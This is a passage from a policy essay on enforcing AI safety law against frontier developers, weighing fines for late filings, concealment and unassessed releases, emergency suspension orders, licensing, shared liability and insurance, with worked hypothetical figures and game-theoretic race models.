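Heavy penalties could also discourage companies from admitting mistakes, though low ones don't necessarily encourage it. Suppose a developer discovers an incident that it must report. Reporting it will cost $5 million in lost business, and there is a 10 percent chance that the state will find out anyway. If the fine for concealment is $1 million, the expected penalty for staying silent is $100,000, so the developer stays silent. A $100 million fine raises the expected penalty to $10 million, so the developer reports. The need to encourage reporting is therefore a reason for small fines on companies that report incidents, but not on those that conceal them.

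General law can also affect a developer's decision to disclose incidents. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack though SB 53 did not require it to. In his complaint, Bonta now uses the company's statements against it and contrasts the 27 incidents it had made public with the more than 80 it admitted to investigators. Another developer might conclude that OpenAI should have disclosed either everything at the start or nothing at all.

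## An enforcement scheme for frontier developers

A single scale of fines can't deal with a late report, an invented test result and a dangerous model that a company refuses to switch off. An enforcement scheme could treat these as three classes of violation, each with its own methods of detection, penalties, deadlines and orders. This section describes one possible design, based partly on the pollution studies and partly on the theory of fines. The rest is judgement, since no government has tried such a scheme on companies racing to release AI models.

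### Three classes of violation

| | Late or incomplete paperwork | Concealment or false reporting | Continuing a dangerous activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Compare filings with the models in use | Rewards for insiders, unannounced checks, repeated tests | A check before each release, and auditors inside the company |
| Penalty | A daily charge from the due date, set above what the delay saves | The larger of gain and expected harm, divided by the chance of discovery | A daily fine above the daily profit, plus the profit already made |
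| Deadline | 10 days to correct, after which the charge doubles | 5 days to hand over records | 24 hours to stop |
| Order | File the missing document | Preserve and open the records; accept an outside monitor | Suspend the model or activity |
| Main support | Pollution evidence | Theory, with some evidence on audits | Theory and judgement |

A developer could commit any of these violations with a single safety assessment. If it finished the assessment before release but filed it a week late, it has committed a paperwork violation. If it reported an assessment it never ran, it has lied. If it released the model without an assessment and keeps it running, it is continuing an activity whose danger nobody has measured. Dated test logs would usually show which happened.

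Ordinary fines are probably enough to enforce paperwork rules. Suppose a developer saves $1 million in staff time by filing a report 30 days late, and the regulator notices nine late reports in ten. A charge of $40,000 a day makes the expected penalty $1.08 million, more than the saving. Much smaller fines changed the behaviour of paper mills, and daily fines worked on Chinese factories that inspectors had already caught. Because the charge runs from the due date, it also covers the days before the regulator notices. The 10-day limit, like the other deadlines in the table, is a guess at what a competent company could manage.

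Fines for concealment must be much larger because concealment often succeeds. If hiding an incident saves a company $50 million and has a 10 percent chance of being discovered, the fine has to be $500 million, even if the company pays at once. If rewards for employees and surprise checks raise that chance to 40 percent, $125 million is enough. These figures are theoretical. The Gujarat experiment supports paying auditors from a central pool and checking their work, but nobody has tested rewards or surprise checks on AI developers.

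Bigger fines give a company more reason to hide violations, so concealing a violation should carry its own fine, on top of the fine for the violation. A company that reports its own violation on time should pay back only what it gained from it.

To stop a dangerous activity, the scheme relies on an order backed by a daily fine for defying it. Court orders did cut pollution from coal plants, but typically only after six years of litigation. No pollution study has tested an order that takes effect in a day against a company racing its competitors.

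Detection in all three classes depends on what outsiders can see. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier models in ways that independent auditors can verify. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests giving auditors the same access as privileged employees and interviewing potential whistleblowers.

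### Three months ahead of a rival

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion has a new model ready on 1 March. The law requires a three-month safety assessment, and a rival will release a similar model on 1 June. If the developer skips the assessment, it has the market to itself for three months and earns an extra $200 million a month, or $600 million in total. The regulator has a 90 percent chance of noticing, but some cases fail in court or end without a fine, so the developer puts its overall chance of paying a fine at 50 percent. It would pay three years later and earn 10 percent a year on the money in the meantime.

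The minimum-fine formula gives $600 million × 1.1³ ÷ 0.5, or about $1.6 billion, which is 8 percent of the developer's revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent would be $600 million, but its expected cost to the developer is only $225 million after allowing for the delay and the chance of escaping the fine. The developer would therefore release the model and expect to come out $375 million ahead.

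Now suppose the regulator suspends the model on day 14 whenever it notices the missing assessment. The developer runs the assessment during the suspension and returns to the market on 1 June, the date it could have entered legally. It keeps only 14 days of extra profit, or $93 million. In the one case in ten that the regulator misses, the developer still keeps the full $600 million, so its overall expected gain is $144 million.

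| Enforcement | Expected gain | Smallest fine that deters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine only | $600 million | $1.6 billion |
| Fine, and suspension on day 60 | $420 million | $1.1 billion |
| Fine, and suspension on day 14 | $144 million | $383 million |
| As above, but the developer deposits the fine immediately | $144 million | $288 million |
| As above, and the chance of paying rises to 80 percent | $144 million | $180 million |

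With all these changes, the necessary fine falls by almost 90 percent, to less than a third of the EU's maximum. The deposit removes the benefit of delay, as long as developers that win their appeals get the money back with interest. The chance of paying could rise to 80 percent if the law fixed a penalty for releasing a model without an assessment, because a court would have little to decide.

A developer that had not begun the assessment would do worse, because it would return on day 104, two weeks after its rival. If it lost as much in those two weeks as it gained in the first two, the suspension would cancel its gain no matter when the regulator noticed.

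The suspension also cuts the public's exposure to an untested model from 90 days to 14. But the calculation assumes that customers who joined in the first two weeks bring no lasting advantage. If they stayed and were worth another $300 million, the fine in the third row would have to rise from $383 million to about $1.1 billion, even if that extra $300 million is counted only when the regulator acts. A check before release would avoid this problem because the developer would not have those two weeks to sign up customers.

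### Limits on emergency orders

The regulator could also make a mistake. If it had mislaid a valid assessment, a 14-day suspension would cost the developer $93 million, and a 60-day suspension would cost $400 million. Officials may be too cautious as well, since the public is more likely to blame them for a disaster than for a delayed product. The power to suspend a model therefore needs strict limits:

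- The law lists the permitted grounds, such as a missing assessment or a finding of serious danger that the developer has not fixed.
- The regulator gives written reasons with the order, and shows any secret evidence to a judge with security clearance.
- A judge hears the case within three days, and the government has to prove that one of the grounds applies.
- The order expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it, and each extension has its own expiry date.
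- The judge can exempt users who would suffer serious harm, such as hospitals, if they can use the model safely.
- The government compensates the developer if the grounds turn out to be false.

Anthropic (2026) proposed several similar limits in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published two days before the government forced Anthropic's newest models offline. In one version, the agency could act only on specific violations, not on its own view of the risk. It would normally have to ask a court for a remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, it could issue a provisional order, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic has an interest in keeping the agency's powers narrow because it would be subject to them, but the limits would protect its competitors equally.

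The June order had few of these safeguards. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but barred all foreign nationals. Its letter did not explain which military uses the models made possible. Transformer criticised the lack of any agreed threshold for calling a model too dangerous. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756* allows appeals against administrative decisions on exports, but the controls lasted only 18 days, so even an appeal that took a month would have come too late to save the company any sales.

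Some people would go further and wait before regulating at all. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend avoiding overregulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate competently later. Their recommendation is compatible with starting on the first two classes, which mostly produce information. The argument for waiting is weaker for emergency powers, because a government without them may improvise in an emergency, as the Commerce Department did.

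### What rivals do

A penalty on one developer also affects its competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. In the main version, each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A three-month lead over two rivals that are level with each other therefore raises a lab's chance of winning from 33.3 percent to 38.5 percent. If the prize is worth $12 billion, that lead is worth about $620 million, close to the $600 million in the hypothetical.

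If the regulator enforces the assessment against only one of the three labs, the other two skip it and gain a three-month lead. The complying lab's chance of winning falls to 28.5 percent, which costs it $576 million, and each of the others gains $288 million. That gain would give them a reason to send the regulator weak or false complaints about their rival. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* relays a report that concerns from Amazon's chief executive prompted the June order. Nothing suggests that those concerns were insincere, but a regulator should verify any complaint from another company before suspending a model.

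Equal enforcement protects the compliant lab from that loss, but labs in Gan's contest would still be tempted to skip the assessment, because skipping it is worth $620 million if both rivals comply and $576 million if neither does.

The result changes if a company could lose everything by cutting corners on safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a two-player game in which each player either always develops safely or never does. Two safe players earn 59 points each, and two unsafe players earn 68 each. When an unsafe player faces a safe one, the unsafe player earns 121.6 and the safe player earns 5.4. But unsafe players also risk a disaster that leaves them with nothing.

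If the chance of disaster is 60 percent, an unsafe player can expect 48.6 points against a safe rival, less than the 59 it would earn by being safe. Against an unsafe rival it can expect 27.2, more than the 5.4 it would earn by being safe. So each player prefers safety only if it expects the other to be safe. This holds whenever the chance of disaster is between about 52 and 92 percent. Below that range both players are unsafe, and above it both are safe.

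A sanction that took away everything a violator had won would have the same effect as the disaster. A regulator could therefore manage with a 52 percent chance of imposing it if it could convince each company that the others would comply. Without that trust, it might need a 92 percent chance. Equal enforcement can help create the trust, but only if companies can see that it is equal. The game leaves out a great deal, including partial compliance and races with more than two companies.

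Models of this kind also help explain why a suspension may work better than a fine. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models two teams racing through about 100 rounds of development for a prize of 10,000, in a market worth only 4 per round. Taking away a round's earnings from a team caught acting unsafely made little difference beside the prize and didn't change the results. Slowing the unsafe team down reduced unsafe behaviour, even when the team imposing the sanction slowed itself by the same amount.

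The model assumes that teams copy whatever strategy succeeds, that competitors impose the sanctions, and that a disaster hurts only the team that took the risk. If unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, unsafe development is better for the teams as a group when the chance of disaster is below 33 percent. In that range, sanctions can do harm by slowing useful work. A disaster that also hurt the public would justify sanctions at a much lower probability. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that the harm from slowing useful work disappears if sanctions apply only to teams that have voluntarily promised to be safe. But such a rule, like California's, gives developers a reason to promise less.

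Safety duties may also fail to slow a race. Gan finds that making every lab raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 percent, because the labs respond by racing harder. Setting the same limit on research speed for every lab lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. If only one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the benefit is much smaller. Six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to safety controls and audits but includes no penalties or limit on speed.

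The 75 percent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement, and Gan chose other inputs to fit an assumed racing speed. The ranking of the policies is therefore more useful than the percentages. Timing may also matter. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which two evenly matched firms are willing to pause while their capabilities only slightly exceed what is safe, but race once their capabilities far exceed it. If the model is right, a regulator that waits for a crisis will find companies less willing to cooperate.

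AI Futures Project suggests making every company devote at least 70 percent of its computing power to serving customers and 25 percent to published safety research. A government would find it hard to use such a rule against one company it disliked. However, the rule would slow harmless work as much as dangerous work. A limit on each company's estimated risk would be more precise, but it would depend on the judgement of officials and assessors, which companies could try to influence.

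### Licensing and the agency behind it

A licensing system would require permission before each release, much as the Clean Air Act requires a permit before construction. The companies that would need the licences disagree about how far regulation should go. Anthropic would consider letting an agency seek bans on further releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. It also wants fines that rise with repeated violations and with worldwide revenue, but gives no percentages.

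OpenAI's plan would require a government evaluation before release but would not let the evaluator block the model. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), it would also let developers release a model if the evaluator missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would then depend on the evaluator's staffing. If five developers each released four models a year and the evaluator could assess only 12, eight of the 20 models would be released unevaluated. A government could therefore weaken the rule by cutting the evaluator's budget.

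If a developer had to delay its release whenever the agency missed a deadline, an understaffed agency could hold up the whole industry. As a compromise, the developer could then proceed if an independent assessor chosen by the agency gave a favourable report. A fixed fee of $5 million per release would raise $100 million a year from 20 releases, enough for a small expert agency. The law should set the fee so that companies can't bargain over the agency's budget. Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, and Khan suggests that with so few, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry.

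An agency funded by fees is still exposed to political pressure. Fixed terms for its leaders would help, and so would a right for private groups to sue developers when the agency fails to act, like the one the NAACP is using against xAI.

The Center for American Progress reports that in August 2026 the US administration finalised its supposedly voluntary framework for reviewing models but didn't publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. Outsiders can't tell whether officials apply an unpublished framework equally. Just Security explains that a mandatory system would probably need an act of Congress, because the president can't create one without legal authority. It might also face a free-speech challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether a model's weights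 count as speech, but recommends building in free-speech protections anyway.

### Certification, shared liability and insurance

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary oversight. The government would license several private bodies to set standards and audit developers every year. A developer that joined one would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers caused by misusing its models. It would lose that protection if it was reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful, and it would remain liable for harm from its own use of a model.

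Ball compares AI to electricity and telephones, whose suppliers don't normally pay for their customers' crimes. He also argues that juries would set AI standards haphazardly, and that only about half the money from such lawsuits reaches the victims.

Private bodies might compete for customers by being lenient. Ball answers that the government could revoke a lax body's licence, which would remove the legal protection from all its clients. Careful developers would therefore have a reason to avoid lax bodies. But if most of the industry had joined the same body, the government might hesitate to remove protection from so many developers at once.

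The scheme is weakest against companies willing to absorb penalties. Suppose the protection saves a developer $50 million a year. Losing it for two years would cost $100 million, which would not deter a developer that could gain $600 million by breaking the rules. A company that expected to break the rules might never join. Certification could still help improve standards among willing companies, alongside compulsory rules for everyone.

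*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one frontier developer causes a catastrophe it can't fully pay for, the others should cover the rest. Suppose a disaster cost $300 billion and the company responsible could pay $100 billion. A rival liable for a quarter of the remainder would owe $50 billion. If the chance of this were 0.2 percent a year, the rival's expected cost would be $100 million a year, giving it good reason to monitor its competitors.

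The proposal's main attraction is that rivals understand the technology better than most regulators. The danger is that a company will take more risks if others pay for them. Friedman would normally require the company responsible to pay all it could before the others paid anything. He would also charge riskier companies more, but the measures he suggests, such as computing power and revenue, mostly reflect a company's size, so a large, careful developer might pay more than a small, reckless one.

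Gan's model gives a rough idea of what shared liability could achieve. If each lab counted all the harm its own research might do to the industry, but still competed for the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 percent, compared with 6 percent under a common speed limit. In practice, shared liability would probably reduce the risk less than it does in the model, because labs would pay only after a disaster, and only if courts or governments still functioned well enough to collect.

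Developers could insure themselves against this liability. Friedman points out that large American law firms jointly own insurers, and suggests that an AI version could offer more cover to companies with better safety practices. The insurer would have a financial reason to inspect them, but it would have few past losses on which to base its prices. Ball recalls that uncertainty about liability in the 1980s left vaccine makers, day-care providers and others unable to afford or obtain insurance. Insurance also shouldn't cover fines for deliberate violations, since a company could then break the law and pay only its premium instead of the fine.

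Fines based on the cost of training are mainly useful against developers with no revenue yet. If the model in the hypothetical cost $500 million to train, the maximum fine under California's vetoed bill, 10 percent of that cost, would be $50 million. That is well below the $180 million needed even with a fast suspension. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* adds that developers can keep their computing use under a legal threshold, and that later training can make a model more capable at little cost.

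### Moving abroad and publishing weights

A developer might respond to strict rules by moving to another country. The rules should therefore apply to any company that sells access to its models in the market, wherever it trains them. If complying costs $50 million a year and the market brings in $2 billion of profit, a company would lose far more by leaving than by complying. But it could still train a model abroad and use it only internally, and domestic law could do little about that without the other government's help.

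Published weights are an even harder problem because, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. If the developer in the hypothetical had published its weights on 1 March, a suspension on day 14 could have shut down its own service but not the copies other people had downloaded. For these models, the assessment has to come before publication.
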